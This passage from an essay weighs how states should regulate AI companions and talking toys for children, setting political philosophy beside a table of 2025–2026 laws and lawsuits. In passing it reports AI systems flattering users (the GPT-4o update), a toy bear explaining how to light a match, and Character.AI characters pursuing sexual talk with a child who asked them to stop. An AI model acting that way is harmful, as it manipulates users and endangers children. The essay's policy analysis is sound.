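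These rules are sensible, and they apply to adults as well as children. But the companies that wrote them can change them, and publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. OpenAI had already published its rule against sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, has asked for outside checks. Its *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), which lists Borenstein and Arkin's papers on robotic nudges as further reading, recommends that:

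- people should know who a nudge is meant to benefit and whether it involves deception or manipulation
- governments or independent bodies should consider licensing or certification that helps users to understand the nudges
- a system that nudges people should be able to tell an adult from a child
- its design should include monitoring for unintended consequences.

A certificate might state that the bear comments on unkindness and avoids the subject of religion. Parents could then choose before buying, and an inspector could test whether the bear behaved as described. The drawback of the recommendation about distinguishing adults from children is that the bear would have to collect more information about everyone in the room.

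### The state

An elected government has a mandate that a toymaker lacks, and hardly anyone denies that the state may protect children from physical danger. In PIRG's tests, a toy bear called Kumma explained how to light a match. The state could ban toys from giving such instructions without taking a side on religion or gender.

Many liberals think the state should be very reluctant to go further. According to liberal neutrality, a government shouldn't justify its laws by claiming that one way of life is better than another, because citizens reasonably disagree about this and all of them have to obey the laws. Rawls defended a version of this view in *Political Liberalism* (1993). A neutral state couldn't order the bear to say that God exists, or ban artificial girlfriends on the ground that human love is nobler.

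A neutral state could still set some rules about equality. Rawls thought that schools should teach children their rights as future citizens, so the state could forbid a toy bear from telling Maya that girls aren't allowed to drive trucks for a living. It would have more trouble justifying a rule about what the bear should tell her about housework in marriage.

Perfectionists reply that a state may promote good lives, and that every state already does so when it supports museums or teaches kindness in schools. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, so governments should make sure good options are available. But Raz also thought that coercion damages autonomy, and he largely limited its use to preventing harm. His view gives much more support to funding youth clubs, or commissioning a bear that sends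 children back to their friends, than to punishing Butterworth for loving Lily Rose.

The perfectionist is right that nobody can run a school without teaching some virtues. But a government with the power to make toys praise kindness could abuse that power to promote itself.

Under a reasonable compromise, the bear would respond differently to each of the boy's remarks. Both families want him to be kind to Maya, so by default the bear could point out how she might feel, and his parents could turn that off. It could leave gender roles alone unless parents asked it to discuss them, though it shouldn't tell any child what girls can't do. If he asked about God, it could suggest that he ask his parents. This isn't perfectly neutral, because it treats religion as a matter for the family, but both families could probably accept it.

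### What the law said in December 2026

| Rule | What it mainly restricts or requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Disclosure and protocols for suicide risk | In force since January 2026 |
| California's SB 867 | Access to AI toys | Signed in September; due to start in January 2027 and expire in January 2031 |
| California's SB 1119 ("Adam's Law") | Design of companions for under-18s | Signed in September; main duties start in July 2027 |
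| New York's Article 48 | Design of companions for under-18s | Signed in October; starts in January 2027 |
| The federal GUARD Act | Minors' access to companions; disclosure to everyone | Through a Senate committee in April, but not law |
| The EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative design | In force since February 2025 |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Design and access | In force since July 2026 |

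The GUARD Act will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that the states may move faster than Congress.

### Rules about access

The best argument for restricting access is precaution. A four-year-old can't judge the risks of a talking bear, his parents can't test its software, and there are no long-term studies. State senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the toy ban, asked for a four-year pause so that safety rules could catch up with the technology.

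The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) forbids anyone to make or sell a toy for children under 16 that contains a companion chatbot. This takes the decision away from parents. The Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that the bill would deny children potentially beneficial technology. Mullin (2026) makes a similar complaint about a federal proposal in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

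California's ban also has gaps that a cautious law could avoid. It makes no exception for research or supervised therapy. A trial that compared a plain bear with two talking ones would be hard to run in California, because nobody could make or sell the talking bears there. The four years could therefore pass without the evidence needed to decide whether to end or extend the ban. The ban also covers only toys, so the boy could still talk to the same chatbot on his mother's phone.

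The broader GUARD Act would ban AI companions for all minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with them or encourage them to harm themselves, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Arguments about how toddlers form attachments give little support to a ban for 17-year-olds. The Act's supporters point more to deaths and abuse.

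*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (KERA News, 2026) reports that NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harms from chatbots, many involving children. In one case, characters on Character.AI drew 13-year-old Juliana into sexual conversations, although she had at first written "I'd like it if you stopped". She died by suicide in 2023, and her family was among those who settled with the company in January 2026. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who died in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, are suing OpenAI.

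The Character.AI cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. The lawsuits still put pressure on the company. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a restriction as strict as many proposed laws.

These cases are a strong reason to keep sexual and suicidal content away from teenagers, but a weaker reason to ban every companion, since a safer design might prevent the same harm. According to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026), Newsom vetoed a bill in 2025 that would have kept chatbots from under-18s unless companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't talk about sex or encourage self-harm. He feared that it would amount to a total ban.

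### Rules about design

Rules about design draw on the arguments about manipulation and about a child's right to an open future. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop their companions from doing certain things with under-18s. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), these include:

- expressing romantic interest in the child or claiming to feel emotions
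- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- discouraging breaks
- giving praise or flattery out of proportion to the context.

The law also divides authority between the state and parents by setting defaults that only a parent with a linked account can change. Under these defaults, a child can use a company's companions for up to one hour per session and two hours a day, and the companions don't send notifications or draw on earlier conversations.

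If a child seems about to harm himself, the company must alert a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line. It shouldn't alert the parent if that could put the child in serious danger, as it could if his father hits him.

The law could affect adults too, because a company that doesn't check users' ages has to give everyone the protections meant for children. For example, a woman using such a service might keep her privacy but lose access to her AI boyfriend.

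New York's law puts more limits on what a chatbot may say. According to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, a companion may not present a minor with its "personal opinions or emotional appeals", take the role of an authority figure, or use flattery or sycophancy. The law defines companions to include systems that talk, so it seems to cover the bear.

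In New York, the bear could probably lawfully say "Maya has been waiting a long time" but probably not "I think that was unkind," and a sad voice might count as an emotional appeal. The law also bars unprompted emotion-based questions that go beyond a direct response to what the user said. Depending on how courts read this, the bear might not be allowed to ask "How do you think Maya feels?", which would be a pity because good parents ask the same question.

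New York's rules therefore fit the view that people should teach children kindness without machines. Governor Kathy Hochul stated a narrower aim at the signing, saying that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that "pretend to be their friends, boyfriends and girlfriends", as Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports. The industry group Tech:NYC complained of "vague language", and the complaint is fair about "flattery", which the law doesn't define.

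The EU's rule also protects adults, but its threshold is high. Article 5 of the AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities, such as those due to age, with similar effects. Brookings says the Act bans voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children, but Article 5 doesn't mention toys, so this is an example of what the ban could cover. A companion that keeps its user talking for another minute and a half when he says goodbye would hardly meet the test of significant harm, though one that kept him up every night for months might.

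China's approach is the most perfectionist. In draft rules published in December 2025, its internet regulator told companies not to make dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal, and called for training data that reflect "core socialist values". If the final rules forbid adults to have intimate emotional interactions with chatbots, as Hutchinson reports, they use the kind of coercion that Raz wanted to reserve mainly for preventing harm.

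### Rules about disclosure

Disclosure rules fit best with adults' freedom to choose, because they try to inform the choice without restricting it. Under SB 243, a company must say that its companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. This would help the widower who believes that a person types his companion's messages, but not Butterworth, who always knew that Lily Rose was artificial. Warnings about flattery also seem to have little or no effect on how people judge their own quarrels.

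For users known to be minors, SB 243 also requires a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. Adam's Law is meant to increase protection for children, but it deletes the duties specific to minors, apparently from January 2027, and their replacements don't start until July. California's children may therefore have less protection for six months.

Regulators can also demand information for themselves. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companions for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. Such an inquiry doesn't ban anything, and it can be slow. The commission began a similar study of social media in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. But an inquiry can obtain companies' own data on how their products affect people,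 which is the evidence most needed for the scale argument.

All these rules depend on enforcement. In Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026), Ed Howard of the Children's Advocacy Institute says that some of the best child-safety laws still face legal challenges and that many good ones "simply haven't been enforced yet". KERA News reports that technology companies have helped draft many of the states' chatbot bills, and that some of those already enacted exempt most of the popular chatbots.

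The new limits on flattery in California and New York also cover only minors, but the best evidence that flattery damages relationships comes from adults. Neither law would stop Mark's chatbot from telling him that his joke about Julie was harmless, unless its maker chose to treat every user as a child.
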